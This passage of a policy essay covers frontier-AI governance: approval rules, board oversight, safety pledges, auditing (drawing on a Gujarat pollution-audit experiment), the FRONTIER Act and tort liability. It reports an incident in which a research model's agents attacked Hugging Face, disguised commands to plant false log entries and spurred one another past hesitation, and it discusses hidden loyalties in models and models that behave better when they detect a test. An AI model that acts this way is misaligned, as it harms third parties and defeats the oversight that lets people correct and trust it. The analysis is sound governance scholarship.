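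Some actions, such as copying a model's parameters or running a capable model without safeguards, are too dangerous to leave to one person. A two-person rule requires a second employee to approve them. If 1 employee in 100 would approve something reckless, two independent employees would both approve it 1 time in 10,000. But if there is an even chance that the second simply approves whatever the first did, the figure is about 1 in 200, which is still half the risk of relying on one person. The second person should therefore report to a different manager and see the evidence separately. Nobody at OpenAI ordered the attack, so a second approval could have helped only when staff set up or restarted the tests.

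Both rules depend on records that insiders can't change. A manager who knows he can't delete an order to ignore an alert will think harder before giving it. The usual method is to copy each entry immediately to a store that allows additions but not edits and is run by people outside the team whose actions it records.

The agents in such a test count as insiders too. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had learned to disguise some of their commands, which left small false entries in about 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. Both statements could be true if OpenAI keeps a second record that the agents couldn't reach, but the two reports don't establish whether it does.

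A safety committee can consider risks that no single team sees. OpenAI has an internal Safety Advisory Group that reviews dangerous capabilities and recommends safeguards, but the company's leaders can decide without it. A committee of the board can review the leaders' decisions, and the board can reverse them. None of these bodies was well placed to prevent the July attack, because the important decision fell to on-call staff during a test of a model that nobody planned to release. A committee that meets before launches therefore has to delegate its authority to on-call staff in advance, and support them if they act on a false alarm.

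### The dismissal of Sam Altman

A non-profit controlled OpenAI, and the non-profit's board had a duty to its mission rather than to investors. On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors used the board's strongest power and dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. They announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with them but gave the public no details.

After four OpenAI directors dismissed Altman, more than 700 of the company's about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered them jobs. Many had money at stake, because OpenAI was arranging a sale of employees' shares at a high price. Within five days Altman had a deal to return, and three of the four directors were leaving the board.

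The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the events for OpenAI's new board and attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to worries about product safety or the pace of development. The episode is therefore a test of whether a board with full legal authority can make an unpopular decision last, rather than a case of investors overturning a safety decision. This board couldn't, because the staff could leave, an investor was ready to hire them, and the directors had given neither the staff nor the investor a reason to accept the decision.

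Madison's doubts about an absolute veto also apply to a board's power to dismiss a chief executive. Dismissal threatens every employee's job and savings, so a board will rarely try it and may fail when it does. Delaying a release by a month, or ordering a review of one training run, threatens much less, and few employees would resign over a month's delay. A chief executive popular enough to survive dismissal might ignore these smaller orders too, but ignoring a written order would give the directors a much clearer case for removing him. The directors would also need to hear directly from safety staff, since a board that learns about risks only from the chief executive can't tell when he is leaving something out.

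### Anthropic's dropped pledge

A company can also bind itself in advance, though it may later withdraw the commitment. Anthropic had committed to pause training if its models' capabilities outgrew its ability to control them. It withdrew that commitment in February 2026, when it revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safeguards for more capable models (Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026)). Semafor reported that, under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

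Anthropic's reason was that a developer pausing alone could make the world less safe, because rivals with weaker protections would carry on and set the pace. The argument is reasonable for risks that come from the whole industry. If five companies are about to release models that help with hacking, one company's pause won't keep such a model from criminals for long. The argument is much weaker for accidents inside the developer's own computers. OpenAI's research model attacked Hugging Face during a test, and stopping the test would have prevented the attack whatever OpenAI's rivals were doing.

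Critics of such conditions worry that standards will fall everywhere, because if each company measures its duties against its competitors, the first one to relax its standards allows the others to do the same. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, point out that Google DeepMind and Meta also judge some risks relative to what other models can already do. A similar exception weakened Anthropic's earlier pledge, which the company has since dropped. It allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor lacked them, provided that it admitted the overall danger and pressed the US government to act.

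To its credit, Anthropic explained the change at length, which Stelling and colleagues contrast with unexplained changes elsewhere. But a promise that a company can rewrite gives little protection when keeping it would hurt the company. The events of August 2026 also suggest that pledges predict behaviour poorly. OpenAI paused training, while Anthropic said that its safeguards made a pause on its most capable models unnecessary (Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026)). By the end of the month, Anthropic had also paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

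### What twelve companies have promised

Stelling and colleagues, most of them at the non-profit SaferAI, scored the safety frameworks of twelve AI companies. They took 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover finding risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the company, and each area counts for a quarter of the total score. A score of 0 means the framework doesn't mention the practice, and 100 means it meets the highest possible standard. Vague wording such as "may consider" scores lower than a firm commitment.

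Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent, followed by OpenAI with 33, and Cohere scored lowest with 8. The median was 18. A company that matched the best-scoring company on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent overall and 75 per cent on governance, which means competitors have already made many of the missing commitments.

| Check on management | Highest score | The other companies |
|---|---|---|
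| An executive responsible for risk | Anthropic, 75% | Eight scored 0 |
| A management committee for risk | G42, 90% | Nine scored 0 |
| A function that can challenge management | OpenAI, G42 and NVIDIA, 50% | Seven scored 10% or less |
| Internal audit | Microsoft, 50% | Seven scored 0 |
| A board committee for risk | OpenAI and Naver, 90% | Nine scored 10% or less |

The scores measure what companies have written down, so a careful company with a short document scores worse than a careless one with a good document. The researchers scored Anthropic's policy from before February 2026. SaferAI had helped write G42's framework, which came third. OpenAI scored highly for its committees, but they didn't prevent the failures of that summer. The study is therefore more useful for finding gaps than for deciding which company to trust.

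It also shows how companies weaken their promises. In one revision, xAI changed "would" to "may" in several places. Google DeepMind had named three councils that would oversee its decisions, then replaced them with an "appropriate governance function". Without named councils, it is harder for outsiders to ask whether the overseers met and what they decided.

Laws have begun to penalize developers for violating their own safety frameworks. Under California's SB 53, a large developer can be liable for up to $1 million per violation. This encourages companies to keep their promises, but also to make fewer of them. A legal minimum would avoid the second effect, for example by requiring every large developer to name the person who can stop a training run.

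### Staff who object

Employees often know about a problem long before a board or a regulator does. An employee who reports it may lose their job, shares and future references, while most of the people who benefit are strangers. Protected reporting channels reduce this risk by forbidding retaliation and letting employees report anonymously, without going through the manager the report concerns.

In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign lifelong agreements not to criticise the company, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. When employees have so much money at stake, a company can keep them quiet without openly threatening them. After the report, OpenAI dropped the practice and released former staff from the agreements.

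In the study by Stelling and colleagues, Anthropic and G42 scored 90 per cent for protecting staff who raise concerns, and OpenAI scored 25 per cent. Anthropic lets staff report breaches of its policy anonymously to the executive responsible for it. If the complaint is about that executive, it can go to the board. The company also promised not to use agreements that discourage staff from raising safety concerns publicly. SB 53 protects employees whose work involves assessing the gravest risks, and requires large developers to provide an anonymous reporting channel. An engineer on another team who comes across a danger may have less protection.

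These measures help people who recognise a danger but are afraid to mention it. In late May, a team saw the agents using the message board, but the observation didn't reach the people who could have acted on it. Nothing OpenAI has published suggests that fear was the reason. A company therefore also needs an ordinary, unthreatening way to report oddities, and somebody whose job is to connect the reports.

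### AI-enabled coups

All these checks assume that some people inside an organisation will refuse to go along with something badly wrong. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove this safeguard in governments as well as companies.

Until now, anyone seizing power has needed many helpers. In August 1991, Soviet special forces declined to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed. Suppose a plot needs 1,000 people and each has a 1 per cent chance of refusing and raising the alarm. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them comply is about 1 in 23,000. If AI systems do most of the work and the plot needs only ten people, the chance that all ten comply is about 90 per cent. Popper observed that even a tyrant depends on his secret police, but this would no longer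 be true if software did their work.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe several ways a person or small group could use AI to seize power. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him. The head of an AI company could train a hidden loyalty into its models, which would pass a government's tests and later act against that government from inside its army. A few insiders could keep the most capable model to themselves and use its help with strategy, persuasion, hacking and weapons to gain power before anyone else had a comparable model.

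AI systems might also refuse, but the Hugging Face attack shows how little that can achieve. Some agents recognised that the attack was wrong and left the message board, and at least one tried to stop the transfer of private data, but hundreds of others carried on. OpenAI describes an agent that hesitated because the attack was unauthorised, then resumed when another agent posted "GO". Copies of one model also share its weaknesses, so a thousand copies provide far fewer than a thousand independent checks. Whoever controls training can also try to remove the tendency to refuse.

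The paper recommends that AI companies set rules against this kind of misuse and enforce them on their own leaders, check models for hidden loyalties, and share their most capable systems with several other parties. It also recommends that governments set principles for their own use of AI, oversee the leading developers, and buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, so that a hidden loyalty in one company's models would not give whoever it serves control of the whole army. The internal checks described above would also make it harder for a chief executive to plant a hidden loyalty, because altering a model's training would require a second person's approval and leave a record the executive couldn't erase.

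Current AI can't replace an army or a civil service, which is the most obvious objection to these rules. But the rules are meant for systems more capable than people across most kinds of work. They have to exist before such systems do, because a leader who already has an obedient workforce has no need to accept them. Sceptics can also point out that courts, rival companies and other countries would resist a seizure of power, but their resistance would matter less in a sudden seizure than in a slow one.

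A harder objection is that the remedies conflict with other kinds of safety. Sharing the most capable models with more people reduces the risk of a coup but raises the risk of theft and misuse, which is why developers restrict access. A developer could share the models with a legislature, a court and a rival government agency without releasing them to the public, although each new holder gives thieves another target. Testing for hidden loyalties is also unreliable, because a model could behave well until it recognises the situation in which it was trained to act on them.

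An AI trained to refuse unlawful orders could misjudge the law and refuse a legitimate order in an emergency, and an army may not want weapons that can refuse orders on constitutional grounds. Limiting the refusals to a few clear cases, such as using force against a parliament or concealing a change to another model's loyalties, would reduce that risk. The list of cases is meant to restrain the company's chief executive, but it won't do so if the chief executive can edit it alone.

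## Choosing outside inspectors and giving them powers

A chief executive who can rewrite a company's safety rules can often also decide what outsiders learn about them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that most outside assessments of AI developers rely on public information. When developers share more, they share it under private contracts and can influence when the assessment happens, what it covers and what the assessors publish. The paper proposes audits in which independent experts use confidential information to check a developer's claims about safety and security, much as accountants check a company's books.

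Several of these authors work for organisations that evaluate AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, and could gain business from the proposal. But their complaint fits the one outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) report in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that the three investigators had six days at OpenAI's offices and seven questions agreed in advance. The investigators couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

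Government inspectors don't depend on developers for income, and a law can oblige companies to let them in. But Brundage and colleagues don't want to rely on governments alone for the expertise and speed this work needs. They prefer private auditors supervised by a non-profit "auditor of auditors", which would have government-approved standards and the power to revoke an auditor's accreditation. Their model is the board that has overseen the auditors of listed American companies since a 2002 reform, although those companies still pay their own auditors.

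### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on who should choose and pay an inspector comes from a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, described in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). Since 1996, factories there with a high potential to pollute had been required to hire an auditor, who visited three times a year and reported the readings to the state regulator. An auditor who reported high pollution risked losing the client.

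The rules already included safeguards. Audit teams had to be recertified every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could disqualify an auditor for inaccurate reports. Even so, plants paid about 24,000 rupees (480 dollars) for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. At that price, some auditors probably weren't taking all the measurements.

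The researchers worked with the regulator and included all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. About half kept the old system. For the other half, the experiment changed four things:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20 per cent of the readings, typically about ten days later.
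- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Late in the second year, the engineers also back-checked plants under the old system without warning their auditors. This let the researchers compare the auditors' reports with what the plants were emitting.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Soot and dust readings that auditors placed just under the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
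| Soot and dust readings that back-checks found just under the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Readings for all pollutants that auditors falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more truthfully at the plants where the new rules applied. So the improvement came from removing the auditors' incentive to misreport, not from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

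Pollution fell as well, by 0.21 standard deviations on average (a standard deviation measures how widely readings usually vary). The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions. They had the most to fear from an honest report, because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit. In the year before the study, the regulator had cut off the water or power of about a tenth of the plants. The plants would have had little reason to clean up if the regulator had ignored honest reports.

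The four changes were introduced together, so the experiment can't show which mattered most. The changes probably depend on one another. A plant that picks its own auditor can still reward leniency despite back-checks, and a well-paid auditor whom nobody checks can still take a bribe. About 30 per cent of the plants filed no report each year under either system, so better auditing did not stop companies from skipping the audit.

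### Applying the experiment to AI

A regulator could easily copy central payment by charging each large developer a fee and paying the auditors itself, at a rate that covers the work. It could also watch for audits priced below the cost of the testing the auditors claim to have done.

Random assignment is harder for AI than it was in Gujarat, which had hundreds of plants and 42 audit firms in the first year. AI has a few leading developers and few organisations able to examine them, so a lottery might assign a developer an auditor that lacks the right expertise. The regulator could choose the auditor instead. The developer still couldn't dismiss an auditor for an unwelcome report, which is probably most of the benefit.

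Back-checks would have to be more frequent for AI audits than they were in Gujarat, where an audit team could take up to 15 plants a year. If a team falsified all 15 reports, and each had an independent one-in-five chance of a back-check, the chance of at least one back-check was about 96 per cent. At the same rate, an AI auditor that had two clients and falsified both reports would have only a 36 per cent chance of being checked. A regulator should therefore repeat part of every AI audit, which would be feasible because there would be so few.

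A second team also needs something it can measure again. In Gujarat the engineers sampled the same chimney by the same method, and the law set a limit on soot. AI has no such agreed limit, and the developer may have changed the model by the time the second team arrives. Keeping a frozen copy of the version the first team tested would let the second team test the same model. But two honest auditors may still disagree about judgements, such as whether a safety officer could really stop a profitable training run.

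Pollution auditors in Gujarat arranged their visits in advance, so a plant could run its filters just for the day. Surprise visits help prevent this. They do little, however, about an AI model that detects a test and behaves better during it, which may happen without anyone at the company arranging it.

### What each level of access can establish

An auditor with "black-box" access sends requests to a model and reads the answers, as a customer would. With deeper access, the auditor can see the probabilities behind each answer and, at a further level, the intermediate calculations in the model's hidden layers. An auditor may also need the training data, company records and interviews with staff.

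| What the auditor can see | What it can help establish | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The model's answers | How the model behaves on the auditor's tests, such as whether it treats two groups differently | Whether the developer has tampered with the answers |
| Hidden layers | Whether an answer really came from that request, and some signs of lying | Lies unlike those the auditor's tools have learned to detect |
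| Parameters and training data | Whether training gave the model a hidden aim | How managers respond to warnings |
| Records and staff | Whether the company follows its own safety rules | Anything that staff never recorded or won't discuss |

Goyal and colleagues measured how much deeper access helps auditors and tested whether more requests or computing power can replace it. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors on three tasks, varying the access, the number of requests and the size of the auditing network.

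In the first task, the auditor estimated the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups of people. More requests and computing power helped more than access to the model's internals. In the second, the auditor had to detect a developer passing off the model's answer to one input as its answer to another. Internal access was decisive, and access to the early hidden layers helped most. In the third, the auditor had to detect lies by four language models. Access to one hidden layer was crucial, while extra data and computing power helped modestly. On kinds of lies the auditor hadn't trained on, deeper access didn't always help, though more computing power did.

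A regulator can use these results to negotiate over access. If a developer refuses to let an auditor inspect a model's internals for a discrimination audit, the auditor could accept a much larger number of requests to the model instead, though it shouldn't do so if it suspects tampering. But the first two tasks used small models built for the study, and the third used models far smaller than today's leading ones, so the exact trade-offs may not hold for a system like GPT-6 Astra. Other auditing methods might also reveal more with the same access.

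OpenAI's missed warnings in May and June were failures of management that none of the three tasks would have uncovered. Brundage and colleagues therefore want audits to cover the whole company, including its security, how it makes safety decisions and the models it uses only internally. They propose four "AI Assurance Levels", based on how much confidence an audit deserves. At level 1, the best current practice, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can mainly describe a particular system. At level 2, the auditor sees more confidential information, examines the whole company and relies less on what the company says. At level 4, the auditor could rule out any serious deception by the company.

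They recommend level 1 for frontier developers generally and level 2 soon for the most advanced. Levels 3 and 4 aren't yet technically or organisationally feasible, so a clean audit today can't rule out that a determined developer has fooled the auditor. Auditors should state this on the first page of their report. They should also specify which model version and safeguards the audit covers, and the audit should lapse when either changes. Otherwise, if a developer updates its model every few weeks, an audit could remain valid after the version it examined has been replaced.

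To limit the risk of theft, a developer can let only a few members of the audit team read its most sensitive material, and only on its premises. The auditors still choose which questions to ask.

### Evaluators who work inside the company

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to "embedded" evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer with much closer access than a visiting auditor has. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman pledged OpenAI would match this. An embedded evaluator might have seen the agents' message board in May and asked why the tests were still running, while a visiting auditor would probably have arrived months later and received a polished account of events.

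The danger is capture, in which inspectors come to serve the interests of the company they inspect. Even without a bribe, an evaluator who eats lunch with the engineers for a year, relies on them for explanations and hopes to work there one day may start giving them the benefit of the doubt. Duflo and colleagues cite psychologists who argue that auditors can't stay impartial once they're deeply involved in a client's interests. Their experiment gives some reason for optimism, because changing the incentives made auditors much more truthful. But those auditors spent only about three days a year at each plant, so the result may not hold for evaluators who work alongside a company's engineers all year.

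Goyal and colleagues describe a choice between a small group of embedded evaluators with deep access and a larger body of auditors with more independence but less access. A regulator could use both. The embedded evaluators would watch daily work and send their findings to the developer and an outside body at the same time. A separate team that had never worked at the developer would repeat some of their tests. Neither group should depend on the developer for pay, and members of both should wait a year or two before taking a job with it. Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods in both directions, since a former employee who becomes an auditor may go easy on old colleagues.

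Rotating auditors also helps, but only to a degree. Plants in Gujarat had to change auditors after three years, and false reporting was still common, presumably because the plants chose the replacements.

### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, is the most detailed American plan for compulsory inspection. Developers that have spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years and have revenue above $50 million would need a yearly audit of whether they follow their own safety frameworks. Those with at least $10 billion in spending and $5 billion in revenue would also need a licensed verifier to judge whether the frameworks are good enough.

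Under the bill, the developer would hire and pay the yearly auditor. Neither could have a financial interest in the other, and the fee couldn't depend on the result. But nothing in the audit section stops a developer from hiring a more lenient auditor the next year, and Gujarat's auditors faced this same pressure. Congress could fix this cheaply by having the government assign auditors and funding them through a fee on developers, similar to the registration fee the bill already charges large ones.

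Auditors and verifiers would have a right to the records, systems and staff they reasonably need. The developer could make the yearly auditor work on its premises and restrict note-taking. It would have to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit within 30 days, with a reason for each redaction. Verifiers would report at least every six months, to the government and the developer at the same time, which makes it harder for the developer to soften a finding before officials see it. Verifiers would also have to disclose any serious limit on their access, so a restriction like OpenAI's list of seven questions would appear in the report.

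A verifier would lose its licence if the models it verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer ignored. This rewards accuracy, as the second-year pay did in Gujarat. It may also encourage verifiers to recommend every precaution they can think of, so that they can point to the right one later. Developers would then struggle to tell urgent recommendations from defensive ones.

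The standard is loose because it counts safeguards as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. If a developer persuaded a verifier that its model would bring 500 billion dollars in benefits, the model would pass even with a 10 per cent chance of causing a trillion-dollar disaster, because the expected loss is only 100 billion. Many people would want a limit on the chance of disaster however large the benefits are, particularly if they would bear the losses while others received the benefits.

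If a catastrophe were imminent, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days, renewable only with a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing where the Secretary would have to justify the order. Disobeying the order could cost the developer $10 million a day for each violation. A verifier who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary.

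That power covers internal models, which is an advantage after the Hugging Face attack. But it applies only when a catastrophe is present or impending, and the bill defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in damage. If a verifier found a broken safeguard months before anyone was in danger, it could recommend a repair, but the Secretary couldn't yet suspend the model. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that campaigns for this kind of verification, supports the bill but wants the government to be able to push companies to close gaps earlier. A sensible first power would be an order to repair one safeguard by a set date, which officials would be less afraid to use than a suspension.

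The bill would also stop states from imposing their own duties on developers for transparency, auditing and incident reporting on catastrophic AI risks. Its sponsors have in mind laws such as California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. Developers would have a single set of rules, but if the federal auditors proved weak, no state could require better auditors.

OpenAI supports the bill's independent audits but has not endorsed the whole bill, CBS News reported in *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. The House sent the bill to two committees on 23 July (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). Unless both chambers pass it before the new Congress meets in January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again. Democrats won both chambers in November, and Frank Pallone will probably become the main committee's new chairman (Keith, *Energy and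 Commerce Committee Faces New Direction After Midterm Elections*, 2026). It was still unclear on 1 December what Congress would do about AI, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

### Who can demand access or stop a release

The European Commission already has many of the powers that the FRONTIER Act would create. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Under Articles 91 to 93 it can demand documents, evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do so, and require access to the model and its source code. It can then tell the developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A company that refuses faces the same maximum fine as a deployer that breaks Article 26.

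The Commission doesn't depend on developers for its next contract, so it avoids the problem that corrupted Gujarat's audits. But the rules apply to models on the European market, so they probably don't cover a model that a company uses only for its own experiments, like the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026, covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

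| Arrangement | Status | Who can compel access | Who can halt a deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Law, enforceable since August 2026 | The European Commission | The European Commission, within the EU |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill, introduced in July 2026 | Auditors and licensed verifiers, with fines for developers that refuse | The Secretary of Commerce, if a catastrophe is imminent |
| White House Accord | Voluntary | Nobody | Only the developer |
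| Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI | Voluntary pledges | Nobody | Only the developer |

A voluntary arrangement can provide useful information, and it can start sooner than a law. But a developer is most likely to withdraw access when it has something to hide, so the contract with embedded evaluators should at least let them announce that they have lost access.

### Protection from lawsuits in return for certification

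Developers might accept inspection more willingly if they got something in return. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposes that a government commission license several private bodies to set safety standards and certify developers. Joining would be voluntary. A certified developer would undergo a yearly audit and gain a "safe harbour": people harmed by a customer's misuse of its model couldn't sue the developer for damages.

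The protection wouldn't cover a developer that was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, or harm from the developer's own use of a model. OpenAI could therefore still be sued over an attack like the one on Hugging Face. The certifier could withdraw protection from a developer that broke its standards, and the commission could close down a negligent certifier.

Ball argues partly by comparing AI with other basic services. Fraud victims can't sue the telephone company just because the fraudster used a phone, and a developer can't foresee everything people will do with a general-purpose model. Without a safe harbour, Ball argues, judges and juries with no special knowledge would write the first safety standards, one unusual case at a time. Private certifiers could hire specialists, update their tests quickly and compete to find better methods.

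The telephone comparison is weaker for a model that helps plan the fraud, because the model may write the fraudster's words, which a phone company only carries, and its developer can train it to refuse. Ball does allow for more limited protection. The safe harbour could end above some level of harm, such as 500 million dollars in damage, or certification could create only a presumption of reasonable care, which a victim could try to rebut in court. Either version would give developers more reason to worry about the worst outcomes than a full safe harbour would.

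Certifiers might also compete by being lenient, because they would need developers' business and developers would prefer cheap, undemanding audits that brought the same legal protection. Auditors in Gujarat's old system won clients in much the same way, by being known as easy.

Ball proposes collective punishment. If a lax certifier's client caused major harm, the commission could revoke the certifier's licence, and every developer it had certified would lose protection. This would give developers a reason to avoid certifiers with careless clients.

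Whether this works depends on how likely revocation is. Suppose a lenient certifier saves a developer 20 million dollars a year, and losing protection would cost it 500 million. The developer does better with the lenient certifier unless the yearly chance of revocation is above 4 per cent. Major harms may be rarer than that, and a commission might hesitate to expose half the industry to lawsuits because of one company's failure. The threat of revocation is also weakest for the most serious risks, because a certifier could be lax for ten years before anything happened.

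Back-checks would let the commission catch lenient certifiers without waiting for a disaster. It could repeat part of each audit, publish how often each certifier missed a problem, and suspend those that missed the most. It could also assign certifiers to developers, though that would remove much of the competition Ball wants. Certifiers could still compete for the commission's approval by developing better tests.

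California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, proposed private certifiers and some protection for certified developers in injury lawsuits. Another California bill, AB 1405, proposed a state register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. The FRONTIER Act borrows the idea of competing licensed verifiers, but requires the largest developers to use them and offers no safe harbour in return. That seems better for the public, since a developer that expects to fail an inspection has little reason to volunteer for one.

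## Deciding who pays for harm

A company that expects to pay for the damage its AI system does has a reason to prevent that damage even when no inspector is watching. Tort law, under which people sue those who have harmed them, depends on this expectation. If a company thinks only one victim in five could win a claim, it will treat a possible $500 million loss as a $100 million one and spend less to avoid it.

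Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, argue that tort law should support regulation. They would choose regulation if they could have only one, but tort law already applies to developers that no AI statute covers. Courts can also judge a company's care after the harm, when they know more than a regulator could have known beforehand. But tort law is slow to produce clear rules, because a case can take years and most settle before a judge has clarified the law.

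### The negligence test

Under negligence, a company pays only if it took less than reasonable care. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand suggested comparing the cost of a precaution with the expected loss it would prevent. Suppose a developer could isolate its test computers properly for $2 million a year, cutting the yearly chance of a $500 million loss from 1 per cent to 0.4 per cent. The precaution would reduce the expected loss by $3 million a year, so under Hand's test a developer that didn't take it would be negligent.

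- Expected loss without the precaution: 1% × $500 million = $5 million
- Expected loss with the precaution: 0.4% × $500 million = $2 million
- Expected loss prevented: $3 million

The precaution saves $1 million more than it costs, so omitting it is negligent. A second precaution that cost another $2 million and cut the chance from 0.4 to 0.1 per cent would save only $1.5 million. A developer could reasonably skip it and wouldn't have to pay if the loss then happened.

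Courts rarely have such neat figures, so they look at statutes, expert opinion and what other companies do. Breaking a safety rule or ignoring an industry standard is strong evidence of negligence, as van der Merwe and colleagues explain, but following the rules is not usually a complete defence. Following common practice isn't usually one either. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1932 case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Most tugboats had none, but the court compared the price of a radio with the value of the lost cargo and found a breach of the duty of care. By the same reasoning, a developer that never checked whether its "offline" hacking tests could reach the internet couldn't excuse itself because its competitors hadn't checked either.

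### What strict liability adds

Under strict liability, the developer pays for the harm however careful it was. In the example, its expected yearly costs are as follows.

| | Negligence | Strict liability |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the $2 million precaution | $2 million | $4 million |
| Omits it | $5 million | $5 million |

The developer should take the precaution under either rule. The remaining $2 million of expected loss falls on the victims under negligence and on the developer under strict liability.

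The economist Steven Shavell showed in 1980 why the choice between negligence and strict liability affects how much risky activity people do. Suppose the tests earn the developer $3 million a year before it pays $2 million for the precaution. Under negligence, it keeps the remaining $1 million and runs the tests, although they cause other people $2 million in expected losses. Under strict liability, it would have to cover those losses too and would lose $1 million, so it would run fewer tests or stop. A court applying negligence will ask whether the developer isolated its computers, but will seldom ask whether it needed to run so many tests.

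Strict liability also gives the developer a reason to look for precautions that no court would know to ask about. The victim doesn't have to identify what the developer should have done differently, which is hard for someone outside the company to do.

Its main drawback is that it can discourage useful work. The developer would cancel those tests because they cost it $4 million and earn it only $3 million. It would do so even if the tests also gave other companies $4 million worth of warnings about flaws in their software, which would make them worthwhile for society as a whole. Victims who expect full compensation may also stop keeping backups, although a court can reduce the damages of a careless victim.

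Geistfeld (2026) argues in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that strict liability can leave the people it is supposed to protect worse off. Many victims already have health insurance or other cover. If a company's liability insurance covers the same injuries, customers pay for the second policy through higher prices. Suppose strict liability prevents $4 million of injuries a year but adds $6 million in premiums and legal costs for injuries that people had already insured against. Those people would then be $2 million worse off.

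This objection is strong for ordinary injuries to a company's own customers. It is weaker for bystanders, who may be harmed by a product they didn't buy, and for losses that few people insure against, such as the publication of their medical records.

American courts impose strict liability on a short list of "abnormally dangerous" activities, such as storing explosives in a town. Van der Merwe and colleagues think developing advanced AI could conceivably qualify, but judges are reluctant to add to the list and usually don't apply this kind of liability to makers once a product has left their control. The best candidate is probably testing a hacking model with its safeguards off. Few companies do this, some risk remains even when they're careful, and the developer never hands the model to anyone else. An AI agent that books a clinic's appointments is a poor candidate because its risks are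 ordinary and reasonable care can reduce them.

### Dividing the loss between developer and operator

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued for placing the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. Suppose 1,000 clinics use the same AI booking agent, and the agent has a fault. The developer could probably fix the fault for less than it would cost every clinic to guard against it, so under Calabresi's rule the developer would pay for the harm it causes.

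| Failure | Cost if the developer prevents it | Cost if the clinics prevent it | Who should pay for the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent deletes records without asking for confirmation | $500,000, once | $2,000 each, or $2 million | The developer |
| The agent can open medical notes it doesn't need | $3,000 to inspect each clinic, or $3 million | $100 each, or $100,000 | The clinic |

The developer can add a confirmation step for everyone at once. Each clinic knows which of its folders hold medical notes, but the developer would have to visit the clinic to find out.

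Splitting every loss equally can leave nobody with enough reason to act. In the earlier example, if the developer paid only half of any loss, the $2 million precaution would save it just $1.5 million, so it wouldn't take the precaution. A court should therefore put the whole loss on the party whose failure caused it. When both failed, many courts let the victim collect the full amount from either party and leave the two companies to settle their shares. That protects a patient whose clinic has no money, but it may leave the developer paying for the clinic's mistakes.

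Developers can also use contracts to pass the cost on to their customers. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) reports that one of the largest providers now makes business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. A patient hasn't signed that contract, so they can still sue both the developer and the clinic. But the clause may let the developer recover what it pays from the clinic, and the developer would then have much less reason to add the confirmation step.

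A small clinic has to take the standard terms, so it can't demand a lower price in return for accepting the risk. It also knows less about the model's faults than the developer does. A reasonable limit would let a contract make the clinic pay for losses caused by its own settings, but not for losses caused by defects in the model.

### Answering for a customer's crimes

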